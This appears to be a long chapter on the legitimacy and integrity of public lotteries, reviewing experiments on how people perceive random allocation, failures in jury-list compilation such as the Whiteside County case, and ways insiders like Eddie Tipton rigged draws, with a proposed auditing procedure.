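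In *Rituals of Reason* (2025), Bouacida and Foucart found a similar pattern in two experiments in which participants chose how to allocate a reward to half of their group. They could use an open lottery or a procedure that was just as unpredictable and gave the same success rate but did not look like a lottery. Participants tended to avoid the lottery, particularly when the alternative resembled a test of merit. This is evidence against the view that people object to unpredictability itself, since many will accept an arbitrary result if the procedure appears to reward merit.

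Some people who object to a coin toss may just want different odds. *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources* (2025) followed 301 respondents from 2020 to 2022. Only 17 percent favoured equal probabilities for younger and older patients, while 63 percent gave priority to younger patients and 20 percent to older ones. The paper presents these answers as strong support for weighted lotteries, but someone can prefer certain odds in a lottery and still think that a doctor should decide.

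### Different procedures with the same odds

Eliaz and Rubinstein, in *On the Fairness of Random Procedures* (2014), asked 677 students from 58 countries to compare six pairs of procedures. The two procedures in each pair were essentially equivalent, and the students should have been better than most people at seeing this, because all of them had taken or were taking a course in game theory. The last three columns of the table give the percentages who called the first procedure fairer, the second fairer, or both equally fair.

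| Decision | First procedure | Second procedure | First | Second | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee votes on firing an employee | The chair counts the votes privately, then shows them to her | The chair opens the votes one by one in front of her | 56 | 18 | 26 |
| A class needs an exam date | A student picked at random chooses | All write down a choice and the teacher draws one note | 5 | 52 | 43 |
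| An employer will fire one worker who failed a test | He reads the results in random order and fires the first who failed | He draws from all who failed | 6 | 40 | 54 |
| A mother can give a kidney to one of her twins | The doctor tosses a coin | The mother tosses a coin | 31 | 10 | 58 |
| Two equal candidates want a job | The one whose name comes out of the draw gets it | The other one gets it | 14 | 2 | 84 |
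| Twenty people want one prize | A computer draws names until one has come up twice | A computer draws one name | 21 | 23 | 56 |

The students judged each pair from the point of view of a particular party, such as the committee members in the first case. In that case, opening the votes in public makes one member's vote appear decisive, although all votes count equally. In the kidney case, most of those who saw a difference wanted to spare the mother from tossing the coin that denies one of her children a kidney. These answers concern the burden on those who take part as well as the treatment of those who may lose.

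The exam case is the most useful for designing lotteries. Every student has the same chance of deciding the date under both procedures, but 52 percent thought it fairer if everyone first wrote down a choice. People seem to value taking part even when it doesn't change the odds. The prize case gives a reason not to add steps for show, because drawing until a name comes up twice seemed fairer to 21 percent and less fair to 23 percent.

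Eliaz and Rubinstein used the first four cases to look for consistent types of people. About 31 percent of the students saw no difference in at least three of the cases, and about 30 percent gave the intuitive answer in at least three. The rest fitted neither type. A draw that satisfies people who look only at the odds may therefore leave many others unconvinced.

### Accepting a bad result

Participants in laboratory games decide whether to accept a result that affects them, which puts them closer to the position of someone who has lost a lottery. *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2006) uses two such games. In the first, two players gain by agreeing but prefer different deals. Players treated an unbiased lottery much as they treated an equal split, accepting and rejecting proposals in similar patterns. In the second, a random draw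 determined the offer a player received, and players accepted an unequal offer more readily when the draw was unbiased than when it was biased.

This supports the idea that fair odds can partly make up for an unequal result. The odds also had an effect of their own, because players responded differently to the same unequal offer depending on the draw that produced it. But the players knew whether the draw was biased, whereas a visa applicant generally has to trust what the authority says about it.

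A very small chance of getting the stronger position can also make people more accepting. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. The proposer has the stronger position. When the weaker player had a 1 percent chance of becoming the proposer, proposers made significantly lower offers and responders accepted offers more often than when the weaker player had no chance.

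That is a reason not to treat acceptance as proof that a lottery is fair. If an authority gave a disadvantaged group a tiny chance of winning, its members might complain less even though their prospects had hardly improved. In the opening section's terms, the lottery would have gained sociological legitimacy with almost no normative reason for it.

### Lotteries compared with officials and algorithms

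People usually prefer other ways of deciding to a lottery. Keren and Teigen cite a 1997 survey by Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, who asked a large representative sample in Switzerland how the country should choose sites for nuclear waste. Only 26 percent found a lottery acceptable. More people accepted negotiation, approval by parliament and a decision by foreign experts.

In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (2025), Johnson and Zhang asked a nationally representative sample of American parents how schools should allocate scarce tutoring. The parents judged predictive algorithms fairer than administrative rules, petitions from families, professional judgment and lotteries, with the largest gap between algorithms and lotteries. Tutoring is a hard case for a lottery, though, because some children plainly need it more than others, and parents may reasonably want a method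 that finds them.

Parents' preferences differed by socioeconomic status and politics. Parents of lower status and conservative parents leaned towards the personal knowledge of counsellors and families, while parents of higher status and liberal parents preferred the impersonal algorithm. After reading about algorithmic bias, the parents it would most directly disadvantage opposed algorithms most strongly. So a school district cannot assume its families will share the national preference.

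Jain and colleagues, as the previous section described, would draw lots when equally good models disagree about a person. For *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), Meyer, Kim and colleagues asked 358 American adults recruited online about almost exactly that situation. Each participant considered one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, choosing taxpayers to audit or upgrading airline passengers, and was told that two models agreed with human experts equally often but disagreed with each other about some people. Participants then made eight choices between pairs of remedies, some of which carried a small extra cost.

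When offered the option, participants chose to let a human expert decide 79.5 percent of the time and chose a random decision 27.9 percent of the time. The only remedy about as unpopular as a random decision was giving the bad outcome to everyone in dispute. Participants usually preferred keeping the first model and ignoring the disagreement to deciding at random, although Meyer and colleagues note that keeping the model is no less arbitrary for someone who meets the system once. As in the experiments of Bouacida and Foucart, people preferred an arbitrary result that did not come from an open lottery to one that did.

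These figures should not count heavily against lotteries for scarce goods, because several of the tasks involved no competition between people. If two programs disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, asking a doctor is obviously better than tossing a coin. For airline upgrades, where passengers outnumber seats, participants often suggested a random choice before they had seen the list of remedies. Random decisions were also about 11 percentage points more popular for rewards than for punishments. Still, the preference for human judgment grew stronger as the stakes rose, which is when an authority would most want support for an impartial draw.

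The two American studies appear to disagree about whether people prefer experts or algorithms because their questions were different. The parents in Johnson and Zhang's study compared whole methods of allocation. The participants in Meyer and colleagues' study already knew that two good algorithms had reached opposite conclusions, so many of them wanted someone else to decide.

People can become more willing to accept a random choice when they have reason to suspect the official of favouritism. In Keren and Teigen's last experiment, 81 people rated three ways of allocating a kidney: give it to the first patient, give it to the second, or toss a coin. The coin's average rating was 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient and 5.5 when one patient was the doctor's distant relative. But participants still gave a rating of about 6 to the doctor choosing his own relative, so the coin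 was not the clear favourite. This result supports assigning judges by lot, where the public has a definite reason to fear favouritism, more than it supports lotteries among applicants when nobody suspects the official of knowing any of them.

### Winners, losers and real applicants

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, for unconventional research. A panel first rejects proposals that are not viable or not potentially transformative, and the rest go into the draw. For *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed 325 applicants and received 126 replies. Among respondents, 63 percent found a lottery acceptable for these grants and 40 percent found it acceptable for other kinds of grant. Several said their support depended on the panel first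 making sure that the proposals in the draw were of comparable merit.

Among applicants who already knew their result, 78 percent of winners found the lottery acceptable, compared with 44 percent of those the panel had rejected. The rejected applicants never reached the draw, so losing it cannot explain their lower approval. The acceptance of people who lose the draw matters most, but only five of them replied, three of whom approved, which is too few to show much about that group's views.

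Winners were also more likely to reply (61 percent) than applicants the panel rejected (24 percent). Among respondents who knew their result, 55 percent approved of the lottery. If non-respondents held the same views as respondents with the same result, approval among all such applicants would be about 50 percent. Among the 2019 applicants, who answered before learning their results, 37 of 50 respondents (74 percent) approved. Rejection may have turned some applicants against the lottery, but the two groups applied in different years, and a much larger share of the 2019 group replied.

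Outcomes also influence how people judge decisions that involve no lottery. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 participants that either a lecturer or an AI system had assigned them university course topics. The allocation process was identical in both cases. Participants' perceptions of the process depended on whether they got a favourable topic, not on who had supposedly made the decision. So when winners praise a lottery and losers condemn it, the use of chance may not be the reason. To measure the effect of using a lottery, researchers have to compare its losers with people who lost under another method.

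The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research, comes closer to that comparison because it switched methods within one scheme. Its fellows assess applications for small grants, and those that meet the quality threshold go into a draw. The academy introduced the draw to make the process simpler and more transparent and to reduce the burden on assessors. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications grew from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 and around 60 percent of applicants have reached the draw each time.

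According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the academy's chief executive also said that rejected applicants were more accepting of the result, and that scholars from ethnic minorities submitted many more applications and received many more awards. This is encouraging, since applicants who lose the draw at least know that their proposals were good enough. But the account of how they felt comes from the head of the organisation that runs the lottery. The rise in applications is firmer evidence, although people may apply because they expect better odds, not because they think the method is fairer.

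A small trial at the University of Leeds had a more mixed reception. Of 26 eligible applications for money to improve its research culture, the university randomised only six, which had scored in the upper middle of the field, and funded one of them. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions* (2025), found that applicants, reviewers and moderators saw modest gains in efficiency and modest reductions in bias, or at least in the appearance of bias. They also worried that the method was unfair, blunt and a threat to quality. Davies and Ingram recommend telling people how much chance already affects ordinary peer review. That seems sensible because people in the earlier experiments often compared a lottery with an imagined procedure that would find the right answer.

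### Streaks and clusters

Even people who accept a lottery may misread its results. Keren and Teigen point to a large body of research in which people's intuitions about randomness differ from the mathematics. People often wrongly expect random results to be spread evenly, even over a short sequence. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of a run of four or more identical results is about 77 percent, but many people who see four heads in a row begin to doubt that the coin is fair.

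In a lottery, the same mistake can make an honest result look like favouritism. Suppose 400 families live on 40 streets, ten to a street, and a school draws 20 families for places. Each street gets half a place on average, but there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one street gets two or more places, and a 36 percent chance that at least one gets three or more. If a school official lives on the lucky street, neighbours will find it hard to believe the draw was honest.

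As with the tax audits of Comey and McCabe, the pattern is weak evidence if people noticed it only after seeing the winners. But a particular street has only about a 1 percent chance of getting three or more places, so a parent who had publicly predicted success for the official's street would have good reason to demand an investigation.

An authority can prepare for this by publishing, before the draw, how often it expects clusters of various sizes. The figures would be more convincing then than after complaints have started.

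### Whether checking raises trust

A lottery can lose public support when people distrust the draw itself. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025), an economics paper on ways of allocating goods, notes that people sometimes suspect corruption or faked draws in housing lotteries and call for waiting lists instead. It cites a Brazilian bill to ban draws in a public housing programme and a 2025 New York City Council hearing on replacing the city's housing lottery with a universal waiting list. The Canadian town of Whistler has also used housing lotteries but chose a waiting list, partly because people see it as fair. A waiting list is easier to follow than a draw, but an official can tamper with it too, and it favours people who hear about it early.

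There is little evidence that people trust a lottery more if they can check it. In an online experiment with 929 participants, Pfeuffer and co-authors described AI systems that allocated resources in four scenarios, and varied the outcome and the system's transparency (low, balanced or high). Whether the outcome was favourable predicted perceived fairness, trust and acceptance better than any other single factor. But knowing how a system works is different from being able to check what it did, so this result does not show whether verification helps.

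In practice, too, people can trust a draw that outsiders cannot verify. The New Zealand council drew its winners by giving each proposal a random number in Microsoft Excel. Excel's function produces new numbers whenever the sheet recalculates, so an outsider could not have told whether the council had used the first set. Most survey respondents approved of the lottery, but none of the four questions about random funding concerned the security of the draw. They covered whether random funding was acceptable and whether it had changed how people prepared their applications. The Bulgarian public's renewed trust in the random assignment of judges was also poorly founded.

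Students preferred the coin to other random methods, which suggests that visible equipment may have an advantage over software. But coins are also more familiar, and Keren and Teigen did not vary whether anyone watched the toss. None of the experiments described here compares a draw from an urn with one by software, or tests whether a cryptographic proof reassures people who cannot follow the mathematics. They might trust the proof because independent experts had checked it, or they might find it more suspicious than drawing paper slips from a bowl.

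A good test would give people real prizes, keep the odds the same, and vary only how they could check the draw. It would include some rigged draws, because a reassuring video might raise trust in honest and dishonest lotteries alike. A useful check should raise people's confidence in sound draws and lower it in unsound ones. The researchers would also need to record how many people used the check, and report the losers' answers separately from the winners'.

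## Getting the list of eligible people right before the draw

Even a correctly run draw is unfair if the list of eligible people is wrong. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, but the clerk's list omits 200 of them. If the clerk correctly draws 100 names from that list, each listed adult has a 1 in 8 chance of selection instead of the 1 in 10 required by the rule, and the other 200 have no chance. An auditor who recomputes the draw from the seed will get the same 100 names and miss the error, because the auditor's copy of the list omits the same people.

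*Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) treats assembling a representative pool as the first phase of jury selection. Most of the evidence about bad lists comes from jury selection. The US Constitution entitles criminal defendants to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community, so defence lawyers have a reason to find out where the names came from.

Some list errors do more harm than others. Someone left off the list has no chance of being drawn, while someone listed twice has nearly double the chance when the odds are small. A dead person's name on a jury list mostly wastes a summons. If 20 of 200 names drawn belong to dead people, the court gets a smaller panel, but all the living people on the list still had equal odds. Dead people's names matter more in a lottery for money or housing, where someone else may try to claim the prize.

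### How names go missing

In the early 1990s, a federal court in Connecticut discovered that its jury list contained nobody from Hartford, the state capital. The program that read the computer file identified each person's details only by their fixed column positions. The town names were slightly out of place, which pushed the last letter of "Hartford" into the column for a person's status. A "d" there meant "deceased", so the program treated everyone in the city as dead.

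A separate error removed the nearby city of New Britain. According to *United States v. Osorio* (1992), the two cities were home to about 63 percent of the Black adults and 68 percent of the Hispanic adults in the area the list was meant to cover. Staff kept using some names from the faulty list after the error was discovered, and in 1995 an appeals court overturned a conviction for that reason.

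Allen County, Indiana, used a program that built its jury list township by township, in alphabetical order, and stopped at 10,000 names. Once the county needed a longer list, the program left out people from Wayne Township, which came last. The list at issue in *Azania v. State* (Indiana Supreme Court, 2002) was missing 87 percent of the Wayne Township voters who should have been on it. About three-quarters of the county's African Americans lived there, so their share of the list fell by roughly half.

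In 2001 and 2002, Kent County, Michigan, chose potential jurors with software that drew from only part of the master list and left out nearly three-quarters of about 454,000 eligible residents. The federal appeals court in *Ambrose v. Booker* (2012) described how the error favoured the suburbs and excluded many Black residents.

A limit on the number of names would have been harmless if the software had shuffled the list first. The first 10,000 names on a shuffled list are a random sample of the full list, so the limit lowers everyone's chance of being drawn equally. On a list sorted by place, the same limit removes whole neighbourhoods.

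The jury list in East Baton Rouge, Louisiana, contained nobody born after early June 1993, which suggests that nobody had added newly eligible adults since June 2011, when people born then turned 18. By the time the omission reached the state's supreme court in 2019, people in their early twenties had no chance of serving. An error like this excludes another year's worth of adults each year, even if nobody changes the program.

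Most shortfalls are less extreme and harder to see. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Minnesota's racially biased jury pools and how to fix them* (2023) describes one group that made up 5.5 percent of the state's adults but 3.3 percent of its jury pools. On average, a panel of 200 should include 11 people from that group, but at the lower rate it would include between six and seven. Even with a perfect list, nearly 14 percent of panels would include seven or fewer, so one panel isn't enough to reveal the problem. Counting everyone on the list would reveal it, because a full count has no sampling error. The authority should also count the people who turn up, since outdated addresses and unanswered letters can make a panel unrepresentative even if the draw was sound.

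### Thirty-three years of unwritten rules

Whiteside County, a rural Illinois county with about 55,700 residents, had problems at nearly every stage. In February 2026 James Mertes, a defence lawyer, visited the clerk's office to ask how it selected potential jurors. His client, Michael Cover, was about to stand trial over a fight in the county jail. Mertes discovered that the county had been excluding qualified people for more than three decades, as the regional news outlet Shaw Local reported in *60 dead people found on Illinois jury panel, triggering constitutional challenge* (2026).

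Clerks had passed the procedure on by word of mouth for at least 33 years. Each year, staff loaded a disc of residents' names into the computer, printed reports of 500 names, and posted questionnaires to those people. When the replies came back, according to Shaw Local, staff removed anyone under 22 or over 79, anyone who owed the clerk's office money, defendants in small claims cases, people with other civil cases pending, and anyone ever charged with a crime, even if a court had acquitted them. Illinois law lets people serve from age 18 and forbids excluding them for economic status.

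The exclusions came after the draw, so a check of the random step would have missed them. Nobody was supervising the list either. The county's jury commission had stopped working in about 2020, and without one, the law required the county board to approve a jury list every September. Mertes found no sign in the board's records for 2024 or 2025 that it had done so.

On 11 March Judge Hany Khoury ruled that the exclusions were wrongful and dismissed Cover's jury panel, the second that judges had thrown out. He also doubted that the rest of the list was still sound, because staff had been drawing panels from it and removing people for nine to eleven months. If staff took all 500 drawn names off the list each time, the remaining names were still a random sample of the original, but if they put back the people they had not excluded, the list gradually lost debtors, litigants and people who had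 faced criminal charges.

The next day, the circuit's judges appointed three jury commissioners, giving the county the body it had lacked. But one of them was the circuit clerk, whose office had applied the exclusions and who would now help oversee the list.

The exclusions also put other cases at risk. Shaw Local's *Whiteside County's wrongful jury selection concerns spill over into Rock Falls beating* (2026) describes a man convicted in December 2025 and sentenced to seven years in prison, who asked for a new trial or an acquittal because of the exclusions. Any defendant convicted by a Whiteside jury in the previous three decades could in principle raise the same complaint, though it might not succeed.

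### A panel with 60 dead people

In late March the new commission asked for a fresh list from the Administrative Office of the Illinois Courts, the state agency that compiles jury lists. The agency sent more than 48,000 names, although the 2020 census had counted 43,495 adults in the county.

The agency compiles a list by merging several files. It starts with holders of driver's licences and state identity cards, keeping only each person's most recently issued record. It then adds anyone on the voter roll who does not match one of those records, and does the same with people who have claimed unemployment insurance.

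Merging files this way can add entries that should not be there. If a woman changes her name on one record but not the other, the comparison may miss the match and list her twice. If a man dies and his licence record is deleted but his voter registration remains, the comparison finds no match and adds him as a new person.

The court, the prosecutors and Mertes had been working out a fair way to draw 200 names from the new list. Staff then produced a panel that included at least 60 dead people, among them Mertes's mother, who had died in 2006. The panel's median age was 72, compared with 43 for the county. Seventy percent of the panel were 65 or older, compared with 22.7 percent of residents, and nobody was under 42.

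Mertes first blamed the voter roll. He argued that driver's licences expire but a voter's registration continues until someone cancels it, so dead voters accumulate and make the list older. This probably explains some of the surplus names, but not the number of dead people on the panel. If all the surplus names belonged to dead people, they would make up about a tenth of the list, and a panel of 200 would contain about 20 of them, not 60. The list could have contained more dead people if it also omitted many living ones, but that alone wouldn't explain why the panel included nobody aged 18 to 41. Based on the county's median age and adult population, that age group should have made up about 30 percent of the list, even with the surplus included. The chance of drawing none of them in 200 names is less than 1 in 10^30.

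A better explanation emerged at a hearing in May. According to Shaw Local (2026), the clerk's software had kept every list that staff had ever loaded, without their knowledge, and was drawing from the old lists as well as the latest state list. Mertes told the court that "all the lottery tickets are being drawn by the elderly and the dead," and the people selected included some who had served as far back as 1991.

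An even draw from all the lists, old and new, would not explain why the panel included no one under 42. If just 20 of the 200 names had come from the current list, the chance that none of those 20 people was under 42 would have been below 1 in 1,000. The youngest person on the panel would have turned 18 in about 2002, so nearly all the names probably came from lists at least that old. Someone may have chosen numbers between 1 and about 48,000, which the software then applied to a much longer file with the oldest records first. This is a guess, but it would explain why so many of the people drawn were dead and why no younger adults were drawn.

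Shaw Local's reports differ on what ChatGPT contributed. Its report on the 60 dead people says the list was to be shuffled and ChatGPT was to supply 200 random numbers, each picking out a juror. Its report on the May hearing describes a plan to use the state list, ChatGPT and the clerk's software together, and says the software was selecting the people. Judge James Heuerman found it "abundantly clear" that the panel had not been chosen in the agreed manner. ChatGPT's numbers may therefore have had no effect on the result, and even ideal random numbers would not have made that file a fair pool.

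Heuerman dismissed this third panel on 14 May. Mertes had argued that the whole state was probably affected, but the ABA Journal's *Dead people on list of potential jurors raises alarms in this state* reports that some county officials disputed this. The software's old lists were a problem in the clerk's office and would affect only counties that used the same program in the same way. Other counties had more reason to worry about the surplus of names, which came from the state. CBS News' *Woman Dead 6 Years Receives Jury Summons After Also Receiving Unemployment Card* had reported an earlier case elsewhere in Illinois, in which the family of a woman from Alsip, near Chicago, had received 18 mailings for her from the state or county since her death.

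### Did five repeated names rule out chance?

For Cover's June trial, a computer program cut the state list of 48,300 names to 12,500, from which the county selected 100. University of Chicago mathematicians spent the weekend before the trial examining whether the selection was random. They had not finished by 9 June, but Shaw Local reported that their work was pointing to irregularities. Five of the 100 had also been on jury lists in the previous four months, which Mertes called "statistically impossible". The day before, according to Shaw Local, he had told the court, "It's not possible it's randomized."

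Five repeats are possible, and how surprising they are depends on how many names were on the earlier lists. In a random draw of 100 people, the expected number of repeats is 100 times the number of earlier names divided by the size of the full list. With 1,000 earlier names and 48,300 on the full list, that is about two. The table gives the chance of at least five repeats for other numbers of earlier names, assuming every earlier name was on the state list.

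| Different people on earlier lists | Expected repeats | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.007% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 1,200 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 4.1 | 40% |

The reported panel sizes suggest a total of around 1,200 names. The office usually printed 500 at a time, which would make 1,000 for February and March, and the April panel had 200. If the total was 1,200, about one random draw in ten would produce five or more repeats. But the real total could be higher or lower. If Mertes compared the June names only with the 200 from April, five repeats would be strong evidence against a random draw.

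If the program chose the 12,500 names at random from the full list just before the June draw, the figures in the table still hold. If the earlier panels came from the same 12,500 and included 1,000 names, a random draw would produce about eight repeats, so five would be slightly fewer than expected. But if the county's rule was to remove people from the list once it had summoned them, even one repeat would show that staff or software had not applied the rule.

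Mertes also reported that one of the 100 people was not on the list of 12,500. This is much better evidence of a fault, because a draw from that list can't produce someone who isn't on it. Unless the name was spelled differently in the two files, it must have come from somewhere else. After the discovery about the old lists in May, the software's stored records were an obvious place to look.

Heuerman postponed the trial again, to 14 July, after 21 hearings on jury selection. Sauk Valley News' *Criminal jury trials resume in Whiteside County after 6-month halt* (2026) reports that Cover's trial took four days. The jury acquitted him of felony aggravated battery to a peace officer but convicted him on another count. The resumption of jury trials does not show whether anyone had identified the source of the repeats or the unlisted name.

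### People who enter more than once

The H-1B visa lottery had a problem with duplicates even though its records were accurate. Before March 2024, the government drew from employers' registrations rather than from individual workers. A worker with job offers from four employers was in the pool four times, although she could use only one visa. The government suspected that some companies were colluding to register the same workers and improve their odds.

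US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that runs the draw, counted 758,994 eligible registrations in March 2023, for about 446,000 people. About 350,000 of them had one registration each, and the other 96,000 had 408,891 between them, an average of more than four each. In its first round, the agency selected 110,791 registrations, or 14.6 percent. Leaving aside the separate stage for advanced US degrees, a worker with four registrations had about a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.854^4) of having at least one selected. If the agency had instead selected 110,791 people from a list that named each person once, everyone would have had about a 25 percent chance.

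In 2024 the agency began selecting people instead of registrations, and identified them by passport or travel document number. Eligible registrations fell by 38 percent, to 470,342, but the number of people hardly changed, at about 442,000. So almost all of the drop was in extra registrations for the same workers.

The new method works only if each worker has a single identity in the system. Someone with two passports could otherwise enter twice, so the rule requires employers to register each worker under only one document. The weighted lottery introduced in 2026 again gives some workers several entries, but the number depends on a published rule, not on how many employers register them.

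### Repair the list, not the result

When an authority finds that its pool under-represents a group, it may try to compensate by changing who gets drawn. A federal court in eastern Michigan once tried to raise the proportion of Black people in its jury pools by randomly removing one in five people who were not Black. If Black people had made up 10 percent of a list, this would have raised their share only to about 12 percent, and those removed would have lost any chance of serving. An appeals court struck the method down in 1998, according to a report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2020).

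Some courts instead send more summonses to areas where minorities are under-represented. The same report mentions a 2014 study of the state court that covers Detroit, which warned that this could eventually give Black residents too large a share of the pool. Extra summonses may be reasonable when the list is accurate but fewer people in some areas reply, though the court then has to keep adjusting the numbers as response rates change. If names are missing from the list, it is better to find them, because sending extra summonses to a missing person's neighbours does not give her any chance of being selected.

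### A procedure for checking the pool

The following steps would have exposed most of the errors described above before anyone drew a name.

1. Write down who is eligible and the legal basis for every exclusion. Give the document to someone outside the office that compiles the list. A written rule in Whiteside County that barred anyone who owed the clerk money would have been easy to challenge, and nobody would have had to visit the office to learn of it.

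2. Count the names at every stage and compare the total with the census. Whiteside's list was about 11 percent larger than the adult population. Some surplus is normal, because people move away and population figures go out of date, but the authority should be able to explain it. In Kent County, a comparison between the full list and the part that the software was using would have revealed the error at once.

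3. Compare the list with the population by age and area. A correct total can hide 5,000 dead people and 5,000 missing young ones. A table of ages would have exposed East Baton Rouge's mistake, and a table of places would have exposed those in Hartford and Allen County. If the authority takes a random sample from the list, it should repeat the comparison and allow for chance. For example, in a sample of 12,500 from 48,300 names, a town with a fifth of the names should get about 2,500 places, and a difference of more than about 115 would need an explanation.

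4. Remove duplicates, using more than a name and address. A father and son may share both, so a loose rule deletes real people, while a strict rule misses anyone who has changed her name. Date of birth and an official identity number help. Staff should examine a sample of the doubtful matches by hand and record how many entries they removed.

5. Check for people who have died or moved away. Staff should compare the list with death records but treat a match as provisional until a second detail confirms it, because a false match takes away a living person's chance. They should also count the removals by area. In Hartford, such a count would have shown that an entire city had died.

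6. Follow known people through the system. Staff can choose a few dozen eligible residents of different ages from every area, and check that each appears exactly once in the final file. They should include people likely to cause trouble for software, such as those with hyphenated names or recent changes of address.

7. Freeze the file that the program will actually use. The official list in Whiteside County was not the file from which the software drew. Staff should therefore export the names from inside the program after loading the list, and check that the number and the names match. Any later correction should go into a dated record that gives the reason. If someone proves ineligible after the draw, staff should record that too and take the next person in the random order, not choose a replacement.

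8. Publish the fingerprint of the frozen file, and the number of names in it, before anyone can know the seed. This commits the authority to the names and their order without disclosing who is on the list.

9. Let people confirm that they are on the list, and leave time to correct mistakes before the final freeze. The simplest way is a private web page or telephone line, but the operator could tell a caller that she is on the list when she isn't.

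With a method called a Merkle tree, people don't have to take the operator's word in that last step. The operator gives each person a secret random code and computes a fingerprint of her record and code together. It then joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one remains, which it publishes. To prove that someone is on the list, the operator sends her the code and the fingerprints that her own was joined with at each level. She can repeat the calculation and check the result against the published value. With 48,300 names, she needs only 16 fingerprints from the operator. Without the secret code, a stranger could compute the fingerprint of a neighbour's name and birth date and look for a match.

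This proves that a person is on the list, but not that the other entries are genuine or that nobody appears twice. An inspector with confidential access to the whole file still has to check for those errors. This kind of proof also works only for people who look themselves up. Parents who want a school place probably will, but few people will check whether they might be called for jury service, so the comparisons with the census matter more for jury lists.

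## Generating a random number that nobody can fix or predict

Once an authority has frozen its list and rule, the seed alone determines who wins. An insider can fix the draw by choosing the seed, learning it early, making the software ignore it, or discarding results until a convenient one turns up.

### Drawing until the favourite wins

Repeating the draw in secret until a favourite wins takes the least skill. By the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, a favourite's 1 percent chance becomes 10 percent after ten runs, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 459. The method also works for several favourites at once. If 1,000 people compete for ten places, the chance that two particular people both win is about 1 in 11,100. A computer running 1,000 draws a second would find such a result in about eleven seconds on average.

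Someone can rig a draw without special software by repeating it until the result they want appears. A record from the Connecticut State Elections Enforcement Commission (2026) shows the numbers 1 to 5 in random order, produced by a free generator on a statistics website. The printout gives the date, range and result, but no seed. Nothing suggests that the staff did anything wrong, but the printout is not proof that they kept the first result. Someone who wanted a particular item to come first would have an 89 percent chance of getting that result within ten clicks.

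The number of runs, *k*, is also a good measure of the methods below. It is 1 in an honest draw and at least 2 if someone can reject a result and get another, even if the seed is perfectly random.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built computers that drew winning numbers for American lotteries. According to Fortune's *lottery probe expands* (2015), 37 states and territories used its random number generators. Tipton wrote software for the generators and added code that let him predict the results on a few days of the year.

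The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes an altered file that checked whether it was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, whether it was a Wednesday or Saturday, and whether it was after 8 p.m. If all three conditions held, the file computed the seeds from facts that Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and how many numbers the game required. Otherwise, the machine produced random numbers as usual.

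In December 2007 Tipton gave a friend, Robert Rhodes, index cards with several sets of numbers and told him that one set would win Wisconsin's Megabucks game on 29 December. An honest draw had almost 14 million possible results. Rhodes won the $2 million jackpot, which came to $783,257 as a lump sum after tax. Three years later Tipton gave him numbers for another draw, but Rhodes had second thoughts and played only some of them, leaving out the winning set.

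Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the code. Wisconsin held two Megabucks draws a week, or 314 from 29 December 2007 to 29 December 2010, and the examiner found that the altered file determined four of them. A tester who ran the machine on any other date would have seen normal output, and even the four rigged results looked random.

Certification also failed, because the file on the Wisconsin machines was not the original software that the association had submitted for outside checks. Rhodes told investigators that Tipton claimed to have given the substituted file the same size and checksum as the approved one. A simple checksum is a short number meant to catch accidental errors, and a skilled person can give two different files the same checksum. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to prevent this, but they help only if someone computes the hash of the file that the machine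 is running.

The fraud came to light through a ticket Tipton had bought for the Hot Lotto draw of 29 December 2010, which won an advertised jackpot of $16.5 million. The Iowa Lottery began asking questions when a company in Belize tried to claim the prize anonymously. A jury convicted Tipton in 2015, although nobody had found the code in Iowa. Sophos' *forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016) attributes the missing code to a wipe of the agency's hard drives. The technical proof came from Wisconsin, which had kept its retired machines in locked storage. An examiner recreated the four draws on them and got exactly the winning numbers.

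Iowa's supreme court overturned Tipton's 2015 conviction because the investigation had taken too long, according to the Associated Press' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017). By then he had agreed to plead guilty over the wider scheme. He received a 25-year sentence and was paroled in 2022.

If the lotteries had taken each seed from a source outside Tipton's control and published it afterwards, anyone could have repeated the calculation and seen that the results did not match the announced numbers. An insider can also exploit a weak generator without altering it. Ronald Harris, who looked for flaws in casino software for Nevada's gaming regulator in the early 1990s, wrote a program that predicted which numbers a keno game would select.

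### A complete draw on paper

Suppose five people, numbered 1 to 5, have applied for two places. The rule is to multiply the seed by each applicant's number, divide by 101 and keep the remainder as that applicant's key. The two applicants with the lowest keys get the places. The authority publishes the list and the rule, and announces that the seed will come from two ten-sided dice, rolled in public at noon on Friday, with 00 counting as 100.

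The dice show 37. Applicant 3's key is 10, because 37 × 3 is 111, which is 10 more than 101. The table gives the other applicants' keys and the keys that a roll of 60 would have produced.

| Seed | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 | Applicant 5 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 74 | 10 | 47 | 84 | 3 and 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 19 | 79 | 38 | 98 | 2 and 4 |

Suppose an official wants applicant 5 to win and knows that the seed is 37 before the list or the rule is final. If he can still change the list, he can swap the numbers of applicants 3 and 5, which gives his favourite the key 10. He could also admit a latecomer as number 6, whose key of 20 would push out applicant 1. If he can still change the rule, he can announce that the two highest keys win, which sounds just as fair and gives the places to applicants 5 and 2.

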